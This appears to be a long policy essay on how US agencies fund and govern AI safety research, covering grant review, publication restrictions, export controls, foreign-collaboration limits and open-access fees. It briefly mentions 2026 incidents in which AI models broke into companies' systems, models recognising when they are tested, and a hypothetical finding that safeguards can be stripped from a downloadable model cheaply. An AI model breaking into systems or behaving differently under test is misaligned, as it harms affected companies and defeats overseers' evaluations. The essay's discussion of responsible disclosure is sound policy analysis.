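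The ranking is fragile. Only three experts rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all of them gave it 5. If one had given it 4, its average would have fallen to 4.67 and its promise score to 19.8, putting it third. The 53 experts made 546 assessments, or about five per area. They chose which areas to rate, and the researchers had recruited them largely from people who had written leading papers in those areas and were likely to think their own subjects important.

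More usefully for funders, the experts rated eight areas as very important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much in them. Some involve protecting AI systems from theft and tampering, for example by controlling access or securing the supply chain. Others involve understanding in detail how models reason. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas probably need larger, multi-year programmes.

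If that is right, both funders spread their money thinly. NSF planned to spend $20 million on up to 18 projects. AISI divided the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) among 60 projects, though it was enough to give $10 million to each of three areas. Many small grants are a sensible way to explore when nobody knows which idea will work, but a poor way to build secure computing systems, where a half-finished project may protect nothing. A funder that uses small grants for everything will tend to neglect such work, whatever priorities its notice lists.

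The survey also predates the 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into real companies' systems, and the experts might now rank some areas differently.

### Who should have the final say

In the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, an NSF programme officer (a scientist, engineer or educator) usually picked three to ten outside experts to assess and score each proposal. The officer considered their advice and recommended whether to fund the proposal, and a division director normally decided.

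OMB's proposed rewrite of the Uniform Guidance would add a "pre-issuance review", in which senior political appointees would examine awards before agencies issued them and could stop a grant that expert reviewers had recommended. Congress has blocked the rewrite until at least 11 December. The block does not completely prevent appointees from stopping such grants, because Executive Order 14332 still applies and reviewers' advice is already not binding on agencies.

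The democratic case for such a review is that the money belongs to taxpayers, who can vote out a president but not a panel of professors. Experts can judge which of two proposals on language models is better science, but they have no special authority to decide whether language models deserve money more than cancer research does, because that depends on what the public values. Experts also have their own interests. As the survey illustrates, the people who know a field best usually work in it, and a panel of them may keep funding familiar ideas. A final check by an outsider could catch a technically excellent project that has little to do with what Congress wanted.

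One argument for leaving the choice to experts is that a political appointee is unlikely to know whether a proposed test of a language model would work. NSF also makes about 8,300 awards a year, or 33 every working day, so an appointee could give each one only a few minutes. The appointee would have to delegate the job, approve nearly everything or look for suspicious words. Any of these would add delay at an agency already behind on its grants.

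Political review is a particular problem for safety research because the results can embarrass powerful people. A study might find a serious fault in a system that the government has just bought, or in one made by a company with allies in government. If applicants expect an appointee to object, they may never propose the study, and nobody could count the projects lost this way.

Elected officials already have a better way to exercise control than a final veto over proposals, because they can choose the topics. Congress can authorize a programme on AI safety, and the administration can write its priorities into the funding notice. Everyone can then see the decision, and researchers can avoid wasting weeks on proposals that have no chance. A veto comes after that work is done, and the public may never learn the reason. If there must be a final political check, it would do less harm if appointees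 could reject a proposal only for conflicting with the published notice and had to explain why in writing.

Expert judgement needs scrutiny too. Bateyko and Levy note that politicians have claimed that NIST's AI safety grants fall short of sound science. That complaint is about quality rather than values, so an independent scientific panel would be better placed than an appointee to settle it.

AI now rejects some grant applications before any person sees them. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* reported that this had happened to half the applications from cybersecurity researchers in a British competition funded by UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder. Automatic screening is cheap, and human reviewers also make mistakes, but a funder can only tell whether the software is rejecting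 good ideas if people read a sample of the rejected applications.

### Whether a new name changes the research

Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 changed the government's vocabulary, and NSF began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". A new name does not necessarily change what an agency funds. NSF has put decades of earlier AI research under the new heading, nearly all of it on systems that are not superintelligent.

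The name could still mislead applicants, because in AI safety "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human. A team working on fog detectors might see the word in a notice and assume NSF did not want its proposal. Reviewers might also prefer projects on powerful future systems to projects on the faults of present ones.

NSF can prevent most confusion about eligibility by defining its terms in each notice. Its 2023 safety call used "learning-enabled systems" in its title instead of "artificial intelligence". The notice defined these as systems with machine-learning components and gave examples from medicine to finance, so applicants could tell from the definition whether they were eligible.

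Changes to grant rules have a much more direct effect on which projects are funded. A State Department bureau that funds human rights work used to warn applicants that AI projects were "not typically considered competitive". It later wrote that programmes "must not" focus on AI without a clear strategic use for human rights. Someone might have applied despite the warning, but the later wording made AI-focused projects without such a use ineligible.

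The new name will make funding harder to track. "Super intelligence" was not among the terms that Bateyko and Levy searched for, so anyone who repeated their study with the same list would miss a notice that used only the new name. Support for AI might then appear to fall sharply in late 2026 even if agencies were spending as much as before. Researchers who want to know whether the order changed what NSF funds will have to read the notices and compare the projects that win grants.

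## When results may be published freely

Suppose the grant-funded university group that studies downloadable models finds that $200 of rented computing is enough to strip a safeguard from one of them. Whether anyone can stop the group from publishing this depends on the terms it has accepted. People often confuse four of these terms.

Freedom to publish means the team decides what to release and when. Under a duty of notice, the team must tell the funder in advance but needn't wait for an answer. Prepublication review gives the funder a right to see a paper before it appears, and sometimes to delay or block it. Classification is a formal decision by an authorised official that disclosing information could damage national security. Only people with a security clearance and a need for the information may then see it.

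Most of the confusion is about prepublication review, because the term covers both a 30-day check for patentable inventions and an outright veto. The difference also affects whether the results stay outside US export rules:

| | What the team must do first | Can the funder stop the paper? | Are the results outside the export rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Freedom to publish** | Nothing | No | Yes |
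| **Duty of notice** | Tell the funder | No | Normally |
| **Review for patents or the sponsor's secrets** | Wait a limited time | It can delay the paper or protect its own information | Yes |
| **Review with a right of refusal** | Get permission | Yes | Not until the funder gives permission |
| **Classification** | Get the information declassified | Yes | No |

### Directive 189

American policy on publishing government-funded research dates from the Cold War, when officials feared that the Soviet bloc was acquiring military technology from American universities. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, sponsored by the Defense Department and NSF, found that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities and open scientific communication.

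President Reagan then issued *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as National Security Decision Directive 189. It covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development.

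Under the directive, results should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the agency must use classification. It must consider classification before making an award and review its awards periodically afterwards. It may not restrict unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

This leaves an agency to either classify the work or let it be published, which protects researchers from officials who are merely uneasy about a paper. Classification is a drastic step, since a campus team might have to move to secure premises or stop work. If agencies had a milder way to restrict publication, they would probably use it more often. Executive Order 13526 of 2009 also bars officials from classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security.

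*Continuing debate over science and secrecy* identified the directive's closing exception for statutes as a loophole. Export control laws, for example, can still restrict unclassified research because they are statutes. The directive is also only presidential policy, so a president could withdraw it without asking Congress.

Agencies have sometimes restricted access to unclassified fundamental research on security grounds, and they did so more after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* describes a 2008 memo in which the Defense Department told its agencies not to impose such restrictions. The department issued a nearly identical memo in 2010. The Federation could not tell why a second memo was needed, but some officials may have ignored the first.

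### How a right of refusal can affect who works on a project

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover technology and software as well as goods. If an American laboratory shows controlled technology to a foreign national, the rules treat this as an export to that person's country, even if the technology never leaves the United States. US permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

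The fundamental research exclusion, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, exempts the results of fundamental research from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if the researchers intend to publish them. Universities would struggle to work under the regulations if they applied to everything in a laboratory. The exclusion's wording dates from June 2016 and remains in the bureau's online version, last updated in January 2025.

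Suppose the language-model team includes a doctoral student from China, and a company offers to pay for part of the work. The team could lose the exclusion as follows:

1. At first the team is free to publish. Its unpublished methods are outside the EAR, so the student can see all of them.
2. The company asks for a clause that lets it refuse publication, and the university signs.
3. The researchers are no longer free to publish without restriction, so the exclusion no longer covers their results. The company does not have to use its veto for this to happen. Guidance from the University of California explains that research stops qualifying as fundamental if the sponsor will consider, as part of its review, whether to withhold the results.
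4. The university must now check whether the export rules control any of the unpublished technology or software, and for which countries.
5. If something needs a licence for China, the student may not see it until the government grants one. The university can apply and wait, or move the student to other work.
6. If the company later gives up its veto or clears the results, the exclusion applies again. By then the student may have missed the main experiments.

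The student can often stay, because technology can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence, and much ordinary AI software needs none for most countries. But the checks take time, so a university may prefer to refuse the clause.

The consequences can be more serious for military technology, which falls under separate arms-export rules. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Export Control Overview* (2020) explains that these rules can cover teaching a foreign national how to design a defence article, even by word of mouth. Nearly all exports of items on the US munitions list need a licence.

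Some sponsor reviews do not stop results from counting as fundamental research. A sponsor may check that a paper does not compromise patent rights, if this causes only a temporary delay, or that it does not reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. If the US government funds the work and requires the right to withhold permission to publish, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats the results as fundamental research only once the team has satisfied the government's controls and is free to publish. A general reminder that the government may classify information does not count as such a control.

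The exclusion covers the results of research but not everything that goes into it. If a company lends the team confidential technology that is subject to the EAR, the technology remains so. The team using a downloadable model has fewer such problems because anyone can already obtain the model.

Researchers can break the terms of a grant by publishing a paper even when the export rules don't cover it. Official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) gives the example of a researcher whose Energy Department grant required clearance before publication. Under that guidance, publishing the paper was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, but ignoring the grant's controls could lead to administrative, civil or criminal sanctions under other laws.

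### NSF grants and defence contracts

An ordinary NSF grant gives the agency no veto over publication. NSF expects researchers to publish promptly, acknowledge its support and add a disclaimer that the views are their own. Its grants are for unclassified work that researchers can release publicly. Researchers who think they have found something the government might need to classify should tell their NSF programme officer.

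Many defence contracts restrict publication by default. Clause 252.204-7000 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), *Disclosure of Information (2016)*, forbids a contractor to release any unclassified information about the contract or any related programme outside its organization, unless the contracting officer has approved the release in writing, the information is already public, or the work is fundamental research.

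The third exception applies only if the project involves no "covered defense information", a category of sensitive unclassified information. The contracting office, the contractor and whoever performs the research must also negotiate the project's scope, and the contracting officer must determine in writing that it is fundamental research. A professor who assumes that university research qualifies could therefore break the contract by giving a conference talk.

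The Department of Defense (2013) revised the clause to address fundamental research, in line with guidance from its leadership. Even so, the *Objectionable Clauses* page of the University of Texas at San Antonio (UTSA) describes the clause as a continuing problem for many universities. UTSA classes a project as restricted if it involves any covered defence information.

Suppose a defence company subcontracts the language-model team to test a model, and there is no written finding that the work is fundamental research. The team must send a request through the company at least 10 business days before it wants to release a paper, explaining what it will release, where and why. The DFARS clause sets no deadline for the contracting officer to answer, so a team that applies on time could still miss a conference. The best time for the university to ask for the written finding is during negotiations,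 when it can still turn the work down.

This clause is for procurement contracts. If a defence agency uses a grant instead, Directive 189 gives a university a good reason to resist a similar term.

### The proposed limits on foreign collaboration

The proposed rewrite of the Uniform Guidance would not give agencies a general power to block papers. It would also bar agencies from limiting public access to a recipient's award records, except for personal, business or other sensitive information that they could lawfully protect. But it would restrict whom researchers can work with.

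The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposes to stop grant recipients from using federal money to support collaboration with a "covered foreign country" or "covered foreign entity". The main precedent is the Wolf Amendment, which has been in funding laws since 2011. It stops NASA and the White House science office from using their money to collaborate bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies unless a law specifically allows it. OMB's proposal would apply to grants across the government, cover more countries and include projects with several partners.

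A country would be covered if federal law designates it as a foreign adversary or a "country of particular concern", or subjects it to certain security-related sanctions or restrictions. Covered entities would include organizations that such a country owns or controls, and those affiliated with its military, intelligence or security services.

These definitions could be broader than readers expect. "Country of particular concern" is a term from a 1998 law on religious freedom, and the State Department has applied it to Saudi Arabia and Pakistan, so the proposal, read literally, could cover an AI laboratory at a Saudi state university. The law firm Faegre Drinker also warned in *OMB Proposes Extensive Reformation of Federal Grant Regulations* (2026) that the restriction would extend well beyond China, and that some international medical trials might need restructuring or other funding.

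Suppose an American professor with an NSF grant wants to write a paper on fog detection with a colleague at a Chinese state university. If the professor works on the paper during grant-funded time, federal money is arguably supporting a collaboration with a covered entity. The collaboration would then need either a statute that allowed it or a finding by the agency's head or a delegate that the work posed no risk to national security and was in the national interest.

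The professor could use private money instead. But the ban would also cover indirect costs, the part of a grant that pays for things like buildings and administration, so the university would have to make sure that none of that money supported the collaboration. The proposal does not define "collaboration", so it is unclear whether a single shared paper would count.

A Chinese doctoral student at the American university would normally be in a different position, because the proposal defines covered partners by their ties to a government, not their nationality. Export rules do almost the reverse. They can keep the student away from controlled technology, but under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a manuscript sent to a foreign co-author counts as published if the authors intend to make it public. The professor could therefore lawfully email the draft to China but break the grant rule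 by working on it during paid hours.

Chinese laboratories could still read the paper once it was published. The ban would mainly stop researchers from exchanging the practical know-how that, as Callon argued, people need to use a paper. That could protect some military advantages, but American researchers would also lose access to their partners' know-how. The ban could especially harm safety research on misuse, where one country's weak safeguards can endanger other countries.

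OMB proposes a "domestic-first framework" for research and development that would also apply to partners in friendly countries. An agency could allow work abroad, or by a foreign organization, only if the work was justified, fitted the programme's aims and served the national interest. Unique expertise or data would count in its favour. A British laboratory could still be a subcontractor, but it could receive an award directly only if a statute allowed this or a senior appointee found a compelling interest.

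### How often sponsors interfere

A right of refusal matters less if sponsors rarely use it. Much of the concern about secrecy has been about companies. *Delay and Secrecy* (Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole, 2015) used data on individual German academics to study whether industry sponsorship leads to restrictions on disclosure. It found strong evidence that industry sponsorship puts public disclosure at risk, even after accounting for the fact that academics with commercially valuable work may be more likely to attract company money.

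This finding does not apply directly to government. A company may want secrecy because rivals could use the results, whereas a research agency can take credit when others use them. But government departments have policies and reputations to defend, which gives them a different reason to interfere.

Public health offers more direct evidence. McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021), in *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, contacted researchers from 208 published trials of programmes on diet, exercise, sexual health, smoking, and alcohol and drug use. Researchers from 104 trials replied, and 98 answered questions about seven kinds of interference, such as pressure to alter conclusions or to delay a report until after an election. Of those 98, 18 reported at least one kind. The most common was a funder's reluctance to publish results it considered unfavourable, which 9 per cent reported.

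Researchers reported interference in 28 per cent of trials funded by government bodies with duties besides research, such as ministries and local councils, and in 19 per cent of trials funded by dedicated research agencies, the closest equivalent to NSF. No researchers with only industry or charitable funding reported any. These differences are very uncertain. After adjustment, the odds of interference were 2.2 times as high for the other government bodies as for the research agencies, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 12.

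The overall figure of 18 per cent is also uncertain. The true share for the 208 trials could be from 9 to 59 per cent, depending on what happened to the researchers who did not reply. McCrabb and colleagues suspect that 18 per cent is too low, partly because they contacted only researchers who had published their trials and so missed any study that a funder had suppressed completely. But the figure could also overstate the problem, because "reluctance" might have meant only a mild complaint.

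Many government funding agreements in Australia require researchers to get approval before they publish, whereas an ordinary NSF grant gives officials no formal power to refuse a paper. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to AI research in the United States. They are more useful as evidence that a public funder may dislike a result for reasons unrelated to security or scientific quality.

An organization can also gain control over a paper without funding it. Times Higher Education's *Funder review rights 'leave researchers in impossible position'* (2026) reported that Caitlin Brandenburg, an Australian researcher, needed a state agency's permission to use data and interview court staff. The agency took more than six months to comment, then edited the results line by line to soften the wording. It also refused to let the researchers disclose its review and edits in the paper.

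Brandenburg and Barnett (2026), in *Oversight of Research Outputs by Public Organisations*, informally compared the rules for reviewing research at Australian public bodies such as police and ambulance services. Some bodies required no review, some could only correct factual errors, and others could change or block a paper without limit. An AI safety team whose grant lets it publish freely might still face similar terms if it needs access to a government's or company's system, so it should read the access agreement as carefully as the grant.

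### When a safety result could help someone cause harm

Some results are dangerous enough to justify restraint in publishing. The downloadable-model team has found that someone can remove the model's safeguards for $200, and has worked out a method for doing it. Developers and governments could use the finding to decide whether releasing such models is wise. The method would help researchers build better defences, but it would also help people who want to misuse the model.

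The case for publishing an attack method openly is strongest when the method adds little to what attackers already know. Other researchers can check the result, and every developer, including small ones that would not be invited into a private group, can test its defences against the attack. Open publication also makes it harder for a company or an agency to hide an embarrassing finding.

Delay makes sense when somebody can use the time to fix the problem. Suppose a flaw affects a model that runs only on its developer's servers, and a fix takes two months. If the attack method is public, misuse costs $3 million a month until the fix. If it stays private, misuse costs $500,000 a month, because some attackers find the flaw themselves. Waiting for the fix therefore reduces the harm from $6 million to $1 million, saving $5 million. Delay would still be a mistake if other developers had the same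 flaw and would suffer more than $5 million of extra harm by hearing about it two months late.

This argument is much weaker for downloadable models. The developer can improve its next release, but it cannot recall the copies people already have. Those copies are just as vulnerable two months later, so delay mostly postpones the harm, and the team has to decide whether to release the recipe at all.

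Under restricted release, the team could publish the $200 figure and share the recipe only with laboratories that work on defences. This keeps much of the benefit and some of the safety, but it makes the recipe a club good, and someone has to decide which laboratories get access. Outsiders also cannot fully check a defence if its designers tested it against a secret attack.

Export rules make this kind of restraint harder. If the team publishes everything, its unclassified results are generally outside the Export Administration Regulations, but if it withholds the recipe, that technology or software may become subject to them under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, even though no sponsor asked for secrecy. The team might then need a licence to show the recipe to a foreign colleague who was helping to design a defence.

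The rules still cover some dangerous publications. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a file that a computer-controlled machine can use to make certain firearms remains subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) even after someone posts it online. A government could try to write a similar rule for working code that removes a model's safeguards. But defenders would need that code to test their own models, whereas a gun file has one obvious use.

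Whether to publish in full depends on how much the details would add to an attacker's abilities and how bad the result could be. An easy variation on a well-known technique is usually worth publishing in full. Restricted release is easier to justify for a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because the correct answers could be dangerous.

### What biology grants restrict

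Biologists have faced this problem for longer. By 2011, two NIH-funded teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A federal advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details of the methods. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay, partly because nobody had a workable system for sharing the missing details with the people who needed them. The advisory board accepted revised versions in March, and both papers had appeared by the end of June. The Dutch government had required one team to get an export licence before submitting its revised manuscript.

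The US government's March 2012 policy on "dual use research of concern" required agencies to identify funded projects that combined any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins with any of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a disease spread more easily. The agency and the researchers would then agree on a plan to reduce the risk, which could cover how and when to communicate the results. If the danger was still too great, the agency could ask for voluntary redactions, classify the research or stop funding it. The policy did not give agencies a veto over unclassified papers, so it was consistent with Directive 189.

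Executive Order 14292 of 5 May 2025 went further by restricting the research itself. It ordered a suspension of federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which can make pathogens more infectious or harmful, until a new policy was in place. It also called for grant terms under which violators could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. OMB lists laboratories that do gain-of-function research among its examples of wasteful spending.

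An agency could not easily copy the restrictions on pathogen research for AI. Officials can list dangerous pathogens, and experiments on them need specialised laboratories. A list of dangerous AI experiments would soon be out of date, and somebody with rented chips could repeat many of the experiments without a grant. Refusing to fund such work could also leave the public knowing less about weaknesses that attackers can find for themselves.

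The early risk plan is easier to adapt. A funding notice could invite applicants to explain what dangerous results they might find, who would advise them and how long they might wait before publishing. A voluntary plan fits Directive 189 better than a veto does. The Bureau of Industry and Security also lets researchers keep the exclusion if they voluntarily submit their work to US government review, provided they release the work in line with the review and any resulting controls.

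Ideally, the plan would be settled before the award. Under the proposed rewrite of the Uniform Guidance, an agency would generally need the recipient's consent to add conditions partway through a project, except for reasons such as poor performance or weak finances. The adviser should be independent of both the agency and the model's developer, since either might want to hide an embarrassing fault. The plan should also set a maximum delay, since Brandenburg had to wait six months for comments.

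## The duty to publish and who pays for it

NSF's ordinary grants give the agency no veto over papers, but that does little for the public if the team never writes one, or publishes it where most people have to pay to read it. Other researchers may also need the team's data and code to check or use the result. A funder that wants papers published, free to read, and accompanied by data and code has to ask for this, and somebody has to cover the cost.

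### What NSF asks of researchers

NSF's *Other Post Award Requirements and Considerations*, a chapter of its grant manual, makes investigators responsible for the content, authorship and submission of their papers. It also says that NSF expects them to submit "all significant findings" promptly for publication, though in practice the researchers decide which findings are significant.

Firmer duties begin when a journal or conference accepts a paper. Under a notice that NSF issued on 22 January 2026, the team must put the accepted manuscript in the agency's free public repository by the time the paper is published. The accepted manuscript is the final text after peer review, usually without the publisher's layout. The duty covers journal articles and papers in refereed conference or workshop proceedings. Posting a preprint online before peer review does not satisfy it, so an AI team that has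 done so must still upload the accepted manuscript.

Since 8 December 2025, NSF has also required teams with new awards to share all the data supporting a publication when it appears. A team that wants an exception must justify it in the data plan submitted with its proposal.

The duty to share code is weaker. NSF used to "encourage" researchers to share software. The January notice adds software to the things they are "expected" to share publicly, within a reasonable time and charging no more than the extra cost of supplying it. Neither the manual chapter nor the notice mentions trained AI models. A model might count as software or as "other supporting materials", but a team that didn't want to release its model could dispute this. An agency that wants grantees to release their models should say so in the funding notice.

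| | What NSF's current terms contain | What they leave to the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| **Permission to publish** | No veto for NSF | What to write and where to send it |
| **Writing up results** | An expectation that significant findings will be submitted promptly | Which findings are significant |
| **Free access to papers** | A duty to deposit the accepted manuscript by publication | Whether to pay the journal to make its own version free too |
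| **Data** | A duty to share the data behind a published paper | Which exceptions to request |
| **Code and models** | An expectation that researchers will share software; no mention of trained models | When to release code and, arguably, whether to release models |

The exceptions are useful for safety research. NSF's examples of good reasons include protecting the validity of results, so the language-model team could ask to keep some test questions secret. The team studying downloadable models might want to withhold its method for removing safeguards. Preventing misuse is not among NSF's examples, but other reasons may qualify. However, the team has to describe the exception in its proposal, before it knows whether it will find anything dangerous.

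### A null result that nobody writes up

Suppose the language-model team spends three years on a training method meant to stop models from recognising tests, and the method has no effect. The doctoral student graduates, the professor starts another project and nobody writes a paper.

The team probably hasn't broken any firm rule. It has no accepted manuscript to deposit, and the strict data rule covers only data that supports a publication. More broadly, NSF still expects researchers to share their primary data, but others are unlikely to ask for data from an experiment they have never heard of. NSF could argue that the failure was a significant finding, but the team might disagree in good faith.

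The public would still get a short account. NSF's older research terms required grantees to submit a project outcomes report, a brief summary for general readers, within 120 days after the end of a grant. The contents of NSF's current manual still list the report among grantees' duties. Such a summary could warn other researchers that the method had failed, but it would probably leave out which models the team had tried and the details needed to check whether a programming error was to blame.

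If failed experiments cost $400,000 and two other groups repeat them because the failure wasn't published, those groups waste $800,000. Writing a plain technical report might have cost $10,000 in staff time. Unpublished failures can also make a safety method look better than it is. If ten teams test a useless method and one gets a good result by chance, that team is the most likely to publish, and developers may then rely on a safeguard that doesn't work.

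*Comments on NSF public access policy still open*, from the publishers' association STM, reported that an earlier draft of NSF's manual included a new requirement for grantees to publish their results. NSF then postponed that edition of the manual, and the current terms still only set an expectation that grantees publish.

In July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed another version in its comment on the rewrite of the Uniform Guidance (FAS, 2026). It asked for a duty to make the results of every funded research project public within 12 months of the end of the award, whether or not they support the team's hypothesis. Researchers could publish in a peer-reviewed venue that accepts null results, or put a report of their hypotheses, methods and results in a public repository. Using a repository would cost little and would not depend on whether a journal publishes failed experiments.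 But the suggested wording has no exception for dangerous results, so a funder of safety research would need to add one.

### How the 12-month delay ended

NSF used to allow an embargo of up to 12 months before the public could read a funded paper for free, which gave publishers time to sell access. On 25 August 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, *Ensuring Free, Immediate, and Equitable Access to Federally Funded Research*, which told agencies to end the embargo and put new policies into effect by the end of 2025.

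The two main civilian science funders developed their policies differently. NIH released a plan in February 2023, a draft policy in June 2024 and the final policy that December (NIH, 2024). NSF sought comments on a draft in December 2024, as part of the manual it later postponed.

The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, had very different views of science policy from its predecessor but arrived at much the same rule on embargoes. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which calls for federally funded research to be transparent and reproducible, and NSF presented its new access rules as a way to carry out that policy. The University of Utah's *Navigating Public Access Policies* explains that NSF made the changes through supplements to its 2024 manual instead of a new edition. The December 2025 supplement dealt with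 data, and the January 2026 supplement removed the 12-month embargo for new awards.

The best evidence that such rules help people outside universities comes from medicine. In 2008 NIH began requiring researchers to make funded papers free within 12 months of publication. In *The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Invention*, Bryan and Ozcan (2021) studied whether inventors then used the research more. They counted references in the main text of patents. These are more likely to reflect what the inventors had read than the front-page list, because lawyers and patent examiners add many of the entries on that list.

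The mandate increased the share of funded papers that were free to read by about 50 percentage points. Afterwards, patents cited NIH-funded research 12 to 27 per cent more often. Bryan and Ozcan found no such rise for research that NIH had not funded, or for funded papers in journals that the mandate did not affect, so general growth in patenting is an unlikely explanation. Citations by academics did not rise, perhaps because most could already read the journals through their university libraries.

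This is good evidence that a grant condition can increase spillovers to industry. It does not show what NSF gains by ending the delay, because the NIH mandate allowed a delay of up to a year. The effect is likely to be smaller in AI, where most papers were free to read long before NSF changed its rule.

### OMB's plan to stop paying publication fees

NSF's current terms let a team use its grant to pay for publishing and sharing its findings. Under section 200.461 of OMB's proposed rewrite, no agency's grants could pay publication costs, including page charges and open-access fees, unless a federal statute specifically required them or the agency approved them in advance, case by case. Congress has blocked the rewrite until at least 11 December.

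Under the Office of Management and Budget's text, a general requirement to make results public does not authorize publication costs, so a researcher could not justify the fees by arguing that NSF's public-access policy makes them necessary. Printing would remain an allowable cost, so a grant could pay to print copies of a paper but would need special approval to pay a journal to make it free online.

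OMB's stated reasons are that publication is not "inherently necessary" to the core objectives of most federal awards, that costs vary widely, and that researchers may publish to serve their own or their institution's reputation. It also says the current rules lead to inconsistent charging.

The first argument works for many awards under the Uniform Guidance. A town can build a shelter, for example, without publishing a journal article about it. But a research grant mostly pays for knowledge, and unpublished knowledge reaches few of the people it could help.

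OMB's point about reputation is stronger. FAS puts *Nature*'s 2026 open-access fee at $12,850 and cites an NIH estimate of $2,565 to $3,104 for an average paper. A researcher who pays the higher fee gets a prestigious publication on their CV, but the public could read the accepted manuscript for free. A cap on fees would address this more directly than a ban and would let researchers pay an ordinary journal without asking permission.

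Section 200.454 of the proposal would also stop grants from paying for subscriptions to academic periodicals. A researcher without a good library could therefore be unable to use grant money either to make papers free to read or to get access to papers that aren't.

### The objections and the $125–185 million estimate

FAS objects that the White House has never withdrawn the 2022 memorandum, so researchers would have to provide immediate access without the money many of them use to pay for it. FAS says this leaves them no way to comply with both policies.

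Depositing a manuscript in NSF's repository is free. The January notice says that the deposit fulfils the public-access duty for publications, and that fees for making the journal's own version free to read are permitted but unnecessary. The duty can still conflict with some journals' rules because, as R&D World points out, these journals allow immediate deposit only if the author pays for open access. A researcher who wants to publish in one of them would have to find the fee elsewhere, get the agency's approval or choose another journal. Researchers at universities that already have open-access agreements with publishers would have less trouble.

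FAS also suggests exempting fees that researchers pay to comply with a public-access rule, up to the amount necessary. Since the free deposit usually satisfies NSF, the necessary amount would often be zero. The exemption would mainly help authors whose journals don't allow the deposit.

The most prominent figure in the dispute is FAS's estimate that NSF's research awards involve $125–185 million of publication costs a year. The calculation is

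annual cost = number of awards × papers per award × cost per paper

Multiplying 8,535 awards by 5.7 papers per award and $2,565 per paper gives about $125 million. Using 6.9 papers per award and $3,104 per paper gives about $183 million, which FAS rounds up. The total matters legally because Executive Order 12866 requires a fuller analysis of costs and benefits for any rule with an economic effect of $100 million or more a year. OMB had classified the whole rewrite as below that level.

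The estimate is rough because it applies NIH's cost per paper to an agency that also funds mathematics and computer science, where many papers involve no fee. The lower figure would fall below $100 million if a little over a fifth of NSF's papers were free to publish, but the higher one would do so only if nearly half were. The sum is also a transfer, as FAS describes it. A ban would give grants $125 million more to spend on research and leave universities and authors to pay the fees or avoid them.

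FAS separately estimates that researchers would spend 49,000 to 118,000 hours a year asking for approval if every paper needed a request that took one or two hours. That is far less than the roughly five million hours NSF applicants spend on proposals, but the requests would produce no research, and most would involve fairly modest sums.

### NSF's first draft of its new guidance

NSF tried to adopt OMB's proposed ban on publication costs before OMB had finished it. On 24 June, NSF's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) opened comments on the first draft of the *Guidance on Financial Assistance*, which will replace the grant manual. The draft still required immediate access to papers, but according to its summary of changes, NSF would disallow publication costs in line with OMB's proposal.

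NSF's draft was also inconsistent. According to FASEB's *Washington Update*, the draft's budget instructions still listed page charges, reprints and fees for depositing data as permitted expenses. A university could reasonably have budgeted for a page charge under one part of the document and had an auditor reject it under another. FAS also noticed that OMB's proposal would let an agency approve a fee in advance, but NSF's draft set up no procedure for this, which could have made it stricter in practice than the rule it was copying.

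Most objections were about timing. NSCA (2026), an alliance of natural science collections, complained that NSF was turning OMB's plans into policy before anyone had considered the public's comments on them. The UC Office of the President's *University of California System Comments on Draft NSF Guidance on Financial Assistance* (2026) warned that if OMB changed or withdrew its proposal, NSF and universities might have to rewrite their policies, award terms and training more than once. It asked NSF to keep its existing approach until OMB issued a final rule, and then to refer to that rule directly instead of reproducing the draft.

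NSF largely took this advice and dropped the ban from its second draft. For now, a team with a new NSF award must provide immediate access and may still use its grant to pay a journal's fee. NSF is only waiting for the government-wide rules, so this would probably change if OMB finalized section 200.461.

### Why the conference rule may matter more in AI

In many sciences, journals publish the main results and researchers discuss them at conferences. In AI, the leading conferences review full papers and publish them in their proceedings, and a conference paper can count for as much as a journal article. The largest machine-learning conferences make their papers free to read and generally charge no separate publication fee. Most authors also post preprints on free servers. A ban on publication fees alone would therefore leave much AI research unaffected, although some computing conferences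 charge them.

Conferences usually require at least one author to register for each accepted paper, and often to present it in person. OMB's proposed change to section 200.432 would let grants pay for attending a conference only if the agency expressly approved it and included it in the award's terms. OMB says this would prevent researchers from using federal money to attend conferences that do not advance a programme's aims.

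The American Association of Physics Teachers (AAPT, 2026) replied that the present rule already deals with this, because attendance must be necessary and reasonable for the work under the award. An auditor can therefore question a trip that has little to do with the research. OMB's version would add a check before the trip, which could stop some waste that an audit would find too late, but researchers would have to wait for an official's approval before every legitimate trip.

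Advance approval suits AI research poorly. When NSF makes a three-year award, the language-model team doesn't know which experiments will work or which conference will accept the papers. After a paper is accepted, the team may have only a few weeks to register. NSF could try approving a number of trips to refereed AI conferences at the start of the award, but the proposed text refers to participation in "the conference", so it is unclear whether general approval would be enough.

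It is also unclear whether a registration fee that an author must pay for a paper to appear in the proceedings would count as a conference cost or a publication cost under the rule. The grant could not pay it without approval in either case, but OMB's two sections set different conditions. Conference attendance must be written into the terms of the award, whereas section 200.461 also allows a publication cost that a statute specifically requires.

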